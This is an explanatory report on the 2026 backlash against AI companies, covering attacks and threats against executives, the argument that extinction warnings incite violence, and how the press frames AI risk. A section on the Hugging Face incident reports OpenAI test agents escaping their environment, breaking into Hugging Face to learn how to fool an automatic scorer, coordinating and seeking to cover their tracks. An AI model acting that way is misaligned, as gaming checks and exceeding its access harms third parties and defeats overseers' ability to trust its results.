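Two days after the firebombing, a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old allegedly fired from a car at Altman's house. The police caught them. News reports described his home as having been attacked twice in three days, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels to the Industrial*, acknowledges that it was unclear whether the pair were aiming at him. OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated. Counting it as part of the backlash assumes a motive that investigators had not announced.

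Altman responded to the firebombing within hours in a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and their small child, which he hoped "might dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house". He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and welcomed good-faith criticism. He also supported new policies to help people through a difficult economic transition and said that the democratic process had to remain more powerful than companies. In the most widely quoted line, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and to have "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". The post also discussed a critical New Yorker investigation of him, published days before the attack, so readers could take "rhetoric" to mean journalism as well as warnings of extinction.

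The attack pleased some people online. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better* (Angelo, 2026) quotes comments such as "He's not scared enough" and "Finally some good news on my feed". Angelo took them as a sign of widespread fear, at least on the internet. A few chosen comments cannot show how common that fear is, and the people who wrote them may simply dislike billionaires.

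### Threats against staff and the companies' security

On 15 April, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's San Francisco offices. He showed a guard an envelope bearing a senior executive's name and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The Wall Street Journal took this account from records of the incident, and The Currency carried it. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. The man presented himself as delivering a warning, so it is not clear whether he was threatening the executive, confused, or reporting something he believed.

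The same Journal investigation, summarised in Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), found that San Francisco police had responded several times in recent months to threats against employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Some people had applied for jobs at the companies, perhaps under false names, then posted hateful messages and threatened executives and staff.

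Liferaft, a company that monitors the internet for corporate security teams, reported that threats against AI executives and data centers rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026. A rise is plausible, but it would make Liferaft's services more attractive, and the company's figure combines threats against people with threats against buildings. The total may still have been small if there were few threats to begin with, and the April attacks probably prompted many of the posts.

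Spending on protection was already growing. Nearly 40 percent of the largest technology companies disclosed spending on executives' security in 2025, compared with about 27 percent four years earlier. Some companies now protect managers known for their central role in developing AI systems, as well as chief executives.

The effect on ordinary researchers is harder to see. The people named on the envelope and in Moreno-Gama's alleged list were executives. But a threat to kill anyone inside a building applies to everyone who works there, and the staff who had to shelter in November 2025 included people with no say over company policy. For most of them, the visible consequences have been small changes in routine, such as hiding a badge on the way home.

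Spying gives companies another reason to tighten security. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have charged a former engineer on OpenAI's product team with hiding a recorder behind a television to capture confidential discussions about its technology. A firm worried about theft might also not want strangers to recognise its staff. So a researcher who avoids wearing a company sweatshirt is not necessarily afraid of the public, although OpenAI issued its November 2025 instructions in response to the alleged threat.

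Anthropic's security measures have drawn criticism. Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that the company was building an extensive system for monitoring activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He cites a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, which lists "activism" alongside terrorism and crime. He also cites a podcast in which Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations center, described an executive's trip to a large city. A monitoring service gave Ellison's team an hour's notice that a protest would start early, and the team took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance.

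Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment, but it had told the Journal in July, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". The company said this helped it notice early when someone's behaviour was escalating. Several people involved in incidents it reported to the police were already on its list.

Anthropic's statement confirms that it keeps records on individuals, and the advertisement confirms that it treats activism as something to watch. Neither shows that it keeps files on people merely for protesting peacefully. The podcast example is about avoiding a crowd. The term "pre-crime" is the Prospect's, and Common Dreams repeated it in its account of the article. In the podcast, Anthropic's security program manager spoke of "predictive and preventative threat engagement", which is vaguer but does suggest acting before anyone has broken the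 law.

One case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a threat is serious. According to The San Francisco Standard, Anthropic told the police that a man had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "in his sights". The man told the newspaper that he was joking. Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its own policy. Few companies would ignore such a message, but without the text the police could not judge for themselves how serious it was.

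### The argument that warnings incite violence

The attack on Altman's home quickly led to a dispute about AI safety advocates. Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the White House on AI, is among those who argue that warnings of extinction lead to violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, gave Goldman a fuller version of this argument, which has four steps.

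1. AI safety advocates tell the public that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and soon.
2. Some of the people who hear this are young, anxious and looking for a purpose, and they believe it.
3. To someone who believes it, attacking those who build AI can look like self-defence.
4. Advocates can foresee this, so they share responsibility for the violence even if they never call for it.

Weiss-Blatt's conclusion depends on the point about self-defence, though she doesn't state it. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argued that after so many warnings of a looming end from people like him, nobody should be shocked if a listener turns to "extreme action". She also mentioned a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence,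 and her accusation is a moral one. In US law, that concession would almost certainly rule out incitement, which since the Supreme Court decided *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) has required speech that is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it.

This case gives some support to the claim about belief. Moreno-Gama allegedly predicted on his Substack newsletter that AI would cause human extinction. In December 2025, he wrote on PauseAI's public Discord chat server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He seems to have taken the warnings seriously, and the document found on him applied them to named people.

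The link between believing the warning and attacking someone is weaker. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone still has to believe that violence would make this less likely, which the warning does not imply. Burning a chief executive's gate does not stop a company with thousands of employees, let alone its competitors. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* called the violence "completely ineffectual" for this reason and suggested that the attackers seemed too disturbed to understand this. Advocates of a pause want a law or a treaty, and an attack makes both harder to win if it discredits them. But a desperate person may not reason this way, and someone who hopes to inspire others, as the document suggests, might think that a small fire could have a large effect.

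The claim about foreseeable harm applies to more than warnings about AI. If millions of people hear a frightening message on any subject, one of them will probably react violently. The same reasoning would hold critics of data centers responsible for the shots at Gibson's house, and it would apply to warnings about climate change or a dangerous medicine. It would be reasonable to ask all these speakers to choose their words carefully, but not to stay silent about a real danger, so much of the dispute depends on whether the warnings about AI are true. Weiss-Blatt calls them "AI panic" and PauseAI calls them a consensus among the foremost experts, so people who hold these opposing views will naturally disagree about who is being reckless.

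### Replies to the argument

David Krueger, an AI researcher, has accused those who blame the advocates of applying a double standard. The most direct evidence of one is in a Platformer column, which shows that company leaders have used the same language. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If such statements lead to violence, the industry's leaders share responsibility for it, and they had far larger audiences than PauseAI. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, added that the warnings now looked increasingly accurate, so he could not see what it would mean to tone them down.

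This reply shows that the criticism has been selective, but not that it is wrong, since both groups could have contributed. OpenAI's complaint was also broader than the argument about extinction. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said after the attack that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such ideas out had consequences. He criticised "doomers" with a dark view of humanity, but also people who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in beachside homes. Fortune (2026) wrote that the laboratories themselves have spent years promoting AI as a dangerous technology, but it also listed sources of anger unrelated to extinction, such as lost jobs, environmental damage, AI in warfare and lawsuits over deaths blamed on chatbots.

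Some critics went further and described the suspect as a PauseAI activist. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence*, he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None was an explicit call to violence, though moderators had issued a warning over one they considered ambiguous. PauseAI said he held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. It also disclosed that it banned him after the news broke, and that a moderator began deleting his messages before colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

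Thirty-four messages in two years is little activity for an organiser, and anyone can join an open server. Elmore added that he had never gone further in the process of joining the organisation. Most of this comes from the group with the strongest interest in distancing itself from him, but outsiders could check the number of messages, and the police can presumably obtain the text. Critics who claim deeper involvement would need evidence of contacts outside the server.

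Stop AI says that Moreno-Gama joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He was told that it would and stopped posting. If this account is accurate, he was already thinking about violence and did not give up the idea after the group discouraged him from discussing it.

PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a leader of Stop AI, similarly said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who studies anti-technology extremism, partly supports this view. He said that the Luddites, English textile workers of the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints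 about machinery. He also warned against confusing groups that want to regulate technology with those that want to destroy it.

Platformer applied the same idea to OpenAI, arguing that people who believe they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. It pointed out that the company had lobbied against a California safety bill and lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

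All of this is plausible, but the case provides no clear evidence for it. Moreno-Gama had access to peaceful groups, and prosecutors say that he attacked anyway. Nobody can count how many people such groups have talked out of violence or how many their warnings have made more desperate. Peaceful campaigning can also be stressful. Sizemore said that some Stop AI members had become anxious about being associated with the attack.

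### Mental illness and research on lone attackers

Most of what is known about the suspect's mental health comes from his lawyers. Ward told the court in April that he had autism and had been in an "acute mental health crisis", according to Fox News. By July she was saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, a loss of touch with reality, and was receiving treatment. Courthouse News reported that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, two months before the attack, and had more than one diagnosis. A prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report.

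The court heard in July that one of his diagnoses would qualify him for diversion, a programme in which defendants receive treatment instead of a normal prosecution, but Ward said that the defence was not pursuing it for now. His psychiatric treatment began before his arrest, which suggests that the illness was not invented for the trial, but this does not show that the illness explains the attack. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Ward also said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI. On her account, his opinions about AI were sincere and the illness explains why he turned to violence.

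Studies of lone attackers suggest that this combination is common. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people who had planned or committed terrorism alone and found that about a third had a history of mental illness. In most cases, other people had known about the attacker's grievance, ideology or intention. *A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2015) compared these lone attackers with members of terrorist groups and found that the odds of mental illness were about 13 times higher among the lone attackers. The title refers to the mistake of treating an attacker as either ill or ideological, when many are both. If Moreno-Gama acted alone, he fits the pattern closely, since he had psychiatric treatment, published his opinions and asked a question about violence in a public forum.

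These studies examined only people who became attackers, so they cannot show how much a belief raises the risk without a comparison to people who held the same belief and did not attack anyone. In the case of AI, polling in 2023 already found that large majorities in both parties believed it could eventually threaten humanity, and only one attack has an apparent link to that fear. The belief therefore very rarely leads to violence by itself. A defender of the incitement argument could answer that one successful attack would be enough, and that a tiny risk per listener adds up when advocates address millions. This is true, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any alarming message.

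Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people on the animal rights and climate movements. When one group used radical tactics such as violence or destroying property, participants became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because it seemed more reasonable by contrast. Radical aims did not have this effect. This suggests that the firebombing did not necessarily damage PauseAI. But the researchers told participants which group had done what, while in April 2026 some commentators were telling the public that the suspect belonged to PauseAI.

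Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, thought the attacker was most likely a disturbed individual, but he also saw parallels with the industrial upheaval of the late 19th century, when technology changed faster than the institutions that might have softened its effects. Psychiatric history may help explain why this man acted when others did not, but it explains little about why AI executives had become a target. Tomic called Altman "kind of the face of AI," and that prominence may be as much of a reason as any warning about extinction.

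### Harassment of scientists in other fields

Scientists in other fields also receive threats. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. More than two-thirds reported bad experiences because of media appearances or comments on social media. Twenty-two percent had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15 percent had received death threats. Six said someone had physically attacked them. The sample was not random, and scientists who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be among all scientists who discussed the pandemic in public.

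Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of AI researchers. Police records and Liferaft's count do not show what proportion of them receive threats, so it is impossible to say whether they are more likely to be threatened than virologists were. The COVID-19 scientists were abused for explaining research and advising the public, whereas most of the people named in the AI incidents run companies that sell the technology. AI researchers who publicly warn of the dangers are in a position closer to the virologists', and may face anger both from people who think the warnings are exaggerated and from people who blame researchers for building the systems at all.

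In *Nature*'s survey, the scientists who were attacked most often were the most likely to say that the attacks had made them less willing to talk to journalists. If threats had the same effect in AI, the public would hear less from researchers who do not speak for a company.

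## How do the news media present AI risk?

Before the threats, journalists covering AI already quoted people from companies more often than independent scientists. Studies of AI news from 2009 to 2024 also found that roughly 40 to 50 percent of articles mention some danger, usually a familiar one such as job loss or fraud. These studies don't cover the 2026 backlash, so the evidence for this year comes from individual stories, especially those about the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

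### How researchers measure coverage

Researchers usually study news coverage with content analysis, which turns a large body of text into counts that other people can check. They collect articles, write a codebook (a list of categories with rules for applying them), and have several people code the same articles to see whether they agree. If the coders often disagree, the categories are too vague to produce reliable counts.

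Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, did all of this by hand. They searched five daily newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018 and drew 399 articles at random, in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's share of the total. Their codebook covered topics, types of risk and benefit, and the people each article cited. Three graduate students tested it on 40 articles and reached an average agreement of 0.8, where 1 is complete agreement. The choice of newspapers matters as much as the coding. The New York Times supplied 1,475 of the 2,485 articles they found, so the results mostly describe one newspaper. (The five newspapers' own counts add up to only 2,211. The missing 274 is exactly the figure for the Los Angeles Times, so the team may have counted that newspaper twice.)

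Reading tens of thousands of articles by hand is impractical, so researchers increasingly have software label the text and check a sample themselves. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to analyse 31,252 articles. The model picked out articles that described an effect of AI, summarised any harms, and sorted each harm into one of seven categories. The researchers compared its labels with their own for 300 articles and 300 harms. On F1, a measure that has a maximum of 1 and falls when a model misses cases or includes wrong ones, GPT-4o scored 0.82 at finding effects and 0.90 at sorting harms. These are good scores, although the people who wrote the model's instructions also decided which answers were correct.

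*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) uses a program that recognises the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risky situation. These "semantic frames" are much narrower than frames in Entman's sense, because a sentence can contain a warning without suggesting a cause or a remedy.

### How much coverage concerns danger

| Study | Articles | Period | Share mentioning a danger (%) |
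|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 399, from five US newspapers | 2009–2018 | 48 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846, from 18 popular free news sites | six months before ChatGPT's launch | 38 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | same set | six months after the launch | 45 |
| Allaham and colleagues | 31,252, from sites in six countries | January 2022–October 2024 | 40 |

The figures are close but measure different things. Chuan's coders looked for any type of risk in the whole article. Ryazanov and colleagues counted an article if one of its sentences about AI contained danger-related language, even if AI was protecting against the danger rather than causing it. The last figure is the share of articles in which GPT-4o found at least one harm. So the table cannot show whether the press has become more or less worried since 2018.

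The comparison of coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch is more informative because the method stayed the same. The number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, though the paper's abstract says tenfold. Multiplying by the shares in the table gives about 50 articles a month with danger-related language before the launch and about 377 afterwards. Most of that increase came from the growth in AI news overall, and only a small part from a change in what journalists emphasised.

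The tone of the danger coverage changed. Two annotators read 400 sentences containing danger-related language, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. The share of sentences in which they judged that it was rose from 35 to 64 percent for one annotator and from 31 to 67.5 percent for the other. Warnings also tripled as a share of the language around AI.

Some of the change in tone may come from a shift in the mix of outlets sampled. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles dated from the six months before the launch, and the five Indian sites had also published very little about AI until then. The team found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the growth in volume could be somewhat overstated.

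Most of the earlier studies that Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed found that news coverage of AI was generally favourable before ChatGPT. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis on three newspapers and a cable news network, also found that most stories were positive about AI, but one of the two most common frames was a frightening one, "Pandora's box" or "Frankenstein's monster".

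### Which dangers

Allaham and colleagues took their seven categories of harm from a database that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. An article could fall into several categories, and the percentages below include only articles that reported a harm. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common in the United States, at 37 percent, followed by deliberate misuse, at 31 percent. Discrimination, system failures and misinformation each appeared in about 20 percent. Across all six countries, unhealthy reliance on AI was the least common, at 9 percent, although companion apps and lawsuits over chatbots have since attracted more attention.

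Loss of control and extinction are counted under system failures, together with chatbots that break their own rules or give unreliable answers, so fewer than a fifth of the American articles that reported harms can have been about AI escaping control, though the exact share is unknown. Chuan's coders found that newspapers described misuse and job losses quite specifically but wrote about threats to human existence and runaway technology in general terms. Among the danger-related sentences from 2022 and 2023, the share mentioning only a broad or unspecified threat rose after ChatGPT's release, from 13 to 28 percent for one annotator and from 16 to 30.5 percent for the other.

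Priorities differed between countries. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles that reported a harm, but in only 29 percent of the Indian and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. American outlets covered misuse the least, and Australian outlets covered it the most, at 39 percent. *A 'New Arms Race'* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared 3,055 texts from The Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The Washington Post was more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper mostly presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. One newspaper cannot represent a country, but the contrast fits the more hopeful opinions that Ipsos found in China.

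Allaham and colleagues also divided the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Harm, as a share of articles reporting harms (%) | Right-leaning outlets | Left-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 43.1 | 36.2 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 36.1 | 24.9 |
| Social, economic and environmental | 25.7 | 36.7 |
| Misinformation | 20.8 | 21.6 |

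Outlets that cover the same category of AI risk may be worried about opposite things. On misuse, right-leaning sites reported that governments might make AI "woke", while left-leaning sites reported that AI could spread far-right propaganda. On system failures, right-leaning sites wrote more about extinction, and left-leaning sites wrote more about weak safeguards in existing products. The right-leaning figures are based on only about 460 articles from the outlets furthest to the right. Among outlets the website rated "right-center", 40 percent of articles mentioned social, economic or environmental harms, a higher share than on the left.

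Studies of British coverage differ on how political it is. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics and discrimination. According to Allaham and colleagues, Roe and Perkins (2023) found no strong polarisation in 671 British headlines. Headlines may be too short to show polarisation.

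The newest of these American data are from October 2024, before most of the fights over data centers. They also leave out much of the press, because the team could collect only 17.5 percent of the articles it had identified. The rest had disappeared or required a subscription or registration.

### Whom journalists quote

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, and people from industry were the largest group of sources, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* adds that outlets rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem at hand, such as publishing local news or delivering coffee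 faster.

American newspapers relied on similar sources. Chuan and colleagues found that 65 percent of articles cited someone from a company, 29 percent a scientist, and 24 percent another kind of expert, such as an ethics scholar. Articles rarely cited politicians, though they did so more often from 2015 onwards. The codebook had a category for ordinary people, but the paper gives no figure for them.

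Journalists quote a small group of scientists. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) examined about 30 years of British and American coverage. According to a summary by Ryazanov and colleagues, ten scholars received 70 percent of the attention given to AI experts, women made up only 6 percent, and industry experts had an advantage over those at universities. The reporters are also few. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a set from four British and American outlets.

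The launch of ChatGPT seems to have strengthened the position of prominent people in news coverage of AI. Afterward, a larger share of sentences about AI contained statements, and a larger share referred to people in charge, such as chief executives and lawmakers. Some of the added statements came from chatbots, though, because journalists had begun to quote ChatGPT as if it were a person.

Affected people appear mainly in stories about particular injustices. One of Allaham's examples from left-leaning outlets was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because a face recognition program had matched her to a carjacking suspect. None of these studies reports how often such people speak for themselves.

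### Robots, hopes and fears

The large studies analysed text but not pictures. Critics have long objected to the stock image of a humanoid robot, or a robot's hand reaching towards a human one, because it gives software a body and suggests that it has intentions. It also leaves out the engineers and data centres that the technology depends on. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who studied stories about AI together at the University of Cambridge, raised another objection in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020). They argued that fiction and stock images usually make intelligent machines white, in colour or apparent ethnicity, and so leave people of colour out of the imagined future.

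Cave and Dihal's earlier *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) helps explain why the robot is so popular. They reviewed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope to be free from work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then lose interest in each other. They hope for power over others, but fear that the machines will rise up against them.

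A picture of a robot in a news story evokes the last of these fears. Journalists most often report harms closer to obsolescence, which is much harder to photograph.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They had been working on computer security problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour during the week of the attack.

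In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, published in Fortune on 26 August, Forlini (2026) wrote that early media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents did not need to steal the answers, because they had already found a way to produce them without solving the problems as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

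This finding is an inference. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and used about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. An AI system's written reasoning may not fully explain its behavior, but the transcripts are much better evidence than journalists had in July.

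On 20 July, before OpenAI had come forward, news outlets framed the break-in at Hugging Face in different ways. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the claim to the company in its headline and called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Fadilpašić's *This one was different from anything we had handled before* (2026) ran in TechRadar under a picture of a robot's hand typing on a laptop. In Fortune, Forlini presented the safeguards on American AI models as part of the problem, writing that they had hampered Hugging Face's defence and that the company had turned to a Chinese model instead.

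After OpenAI's admission, news coverage compared the incident to school. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University compared the test environment to a place for a student, and a subheading described an agent finding the keys to the "teacher's house". *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, a Greek article in Newsbeast, reported that the agents' goal had been to find the answers to an exam. The comparison is easy to understand and roughly accurate, since the agents were cheating, but it suggests a student looking for an answer sheet. METR's agents were more like students who had written down answers and wanted to know how the marker would check them.

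By 26 August journalists had the better explanation, but few headlines included it. AFP's headline, "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report", left out both the motive and OpenAI's name. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, it presented AI in general as the cause.

Fortune's headline named OpenAI and referred to what the company "still hasn't disclosed", so it still raised the question of responsibility. It called the attack "rogue", which suggests disobedience but doesn't explain what the agents were trying to do. Forlini's article quoted the investigators' full explanation of the motive. It also reported that OpenAI had not noticed the breach for about a week and had not published the instructions it gave the agents. People who read only the headline missed all of this except a hint that the company was withholding information.

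Other outlets focused on concealment. CNA's *Investigators say hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported that the agents had researched how to cover their tracks, but did not explain why. The headline of Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* also mentioned covered tracks, and it conflated two of the investigators' figures, since about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

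The phrase "covering their tracks" was accurate, since one in five of the agents that the investigators examined had expressed a clear interest in manipulating evidence. But it implies that the agents were hiding from people, and METR's account suggests that they were mostly hiding from the automatic scorer. The Hindustan Times article itself quoted OpenAI as finding "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", though OpenAI did not answer when a journalist asked whether any agents had tried to fool people.

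The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) briefly reported that the agents were trying to get past a hacking evaluation. That description of their motive is correct but vague enough to fit the July story as well.

Three days later, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quoted the agents' own messages. One agent asked another to accept "permadeath", a video game term for permanent death, and a third argued that its sacrifice could save hundreds. These lines are authentic and memorable, and they make the agents sound like soldiers. Axios also quoted a duller message, in which an agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. That message is closer to what METR described but less likely to attract readers.

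Leaving out the agents' motive affects which remedy seems sensible. Readers who believe that a rogue machine attacked a company will probably want to contain or ban such machines. If they learn that the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, and that the company's monitoring failed to notice, they have reason to ask for better tests, closer monitoring and outside inspection as well.

The alarm also came from people close to the incident. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last, which is more alarming than any of the headlines. Earlier in August, Forlini had used the word "chilling" for details that OpenAI's own staff presented at a security conference, and it is hard to describe hundreds of AI agents secretly arranging a break-in neutrally.

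### Does the press alarm people or advertise for companies?

Critics of AI journalism make two seemingly contradictory complaints. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who blames AI safety advocates for encouraging violence, also blames journalists for spreading what she calls "AI panic" by giving predictions of doom more attention than they deserve. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product but presents the product as a threat instead of a miracle.

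Weiss-Blatt can point to the change in coverage after ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues described the new coverage as "much more alarmist" because AI was now the source of danger in about two-thirds of the danger-related sentences they read. But more than half of the articles from those months contained no danger-related language about AI. The increase also came largely from fraud and abuse, which are real, and only partly from vague threats. To show that the press exaggerates, a study would have to compare the coverage with how dangerous AI actually is, which researchers cannot determine by coding articles. An editor who shares the fears of the scientists who signed the statement on extinction would probably think the 2022 coverage was too relaxed.

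Ordinary publicity is easier to find. Company announcements dominated the British coverage in 2018, and company sources dominated the American coverage of the decade before. Of the articles in Chuan's sample that were mainly about business, 51 mentioned only the benefits of AI and 15 mentioned only the risks.

Vinsel instead objects to frightening stories that take a company's word for how powerful its product is. Counting those stories would require tracing each claim of danger back to its source, which none of these studies did. After ChatGPT's release, statements by executives and experts increased at the same time as warnings. That is what one would expect if Vinsel were right, but it would also happen if independent scientists had become more worried and journalists had called them.

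The reporting on Hugging Face only partly supports him. Journalists depended on OpenAI for most of the facts, and even the independent investigators worked on the company's premises with data it supplied. A story about agents capable of such an attack might also impress some customers. But Forlini listed what OpenAI had left out, and the Hindustan Times article reported that the company had left a question unanswered. Both also reported that OpenAI had been slow to notice what its agents were doing, which a company would be unlikely to publicize in its marketing.

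## Which simplified accounts of AI danger compete in politics, and what does each leave out?

American politicians, companies and campaigners rely on about six short accounts of AI danger. Three are warnings: AI will kill everyone, AI will take your job, and billionaires are forcing AI on the public. The other three are mostly responses to those warnings: the danger is hype or a pretext for laws that suit the biggest companies, restrictions will hand victory to China, and AI is a normal technology. There is some evidence for all six. Each gives one main cause and one kind of remedy, and the people who repeat it tend to leave out whatever would complicate either.

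### AI will kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the fullest popular case that advanced AI would kill everyone in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies train AI systems instead of writing goals into them, so nobody can choose a system's goals precisely. A system may end up pursuing a goal that resembled what its makers wanted only during training. If it became far more capable than people, almost any goal would give it reason to collect resources and stop anyone from switching it off. They conclude that people would be unable to stop such a system, so no country should allow anyone to build one.

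Most people encounter a much shorter account of AI danger. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before 2030 or so, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, cited Coxon when he invited senators to a private briefing.

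The evidence supports parts of the argument for extinction better than its conclusion. Researchers have trained agents that learned the wrong goal, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. Neither case shows that a more capable system would kill anyone. The extinction probabilities that circulate are personal judgements. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent. Both assumed no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. The wide gap between their estimates suggests that neither was calculated from data.

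People who lead with extinction risk say little about who should decide what gets built. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the missing point as the oldest demand in democratic politics, that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone. The extinction account also leaves out everyday harms. In jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), Jasmine Sun recalls telling AI safety advocates in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effect on work. One replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms."

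Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares object that their theory is close to untestable. If it predicts only what a future superintelligence will do, nothing that today's systems do can count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares point to present-day chatbots that have behaved erratically, but if those count as evidence for the theory, the many systems that behave well should count against it. Their defenders can reply that it makes no sense to wait for a decisive test if the test is the catastrophe itself. This argument supports caution, but it doesn't justify the certainty of their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

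### AI will take your job

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the jobs account its best-known numbers. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. People have since repeated the numbers without much of his original wording. Truex, in *Will AI create a permanent underclass*, told Sun that he had forgotten the figure, then offered 50 percent by 2030. Trade unions, Democrats and a growing number of Republicans use the jobs account. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, repeated the unemployment range in November 2025, when he and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed making companies report layoffs caused by AI.

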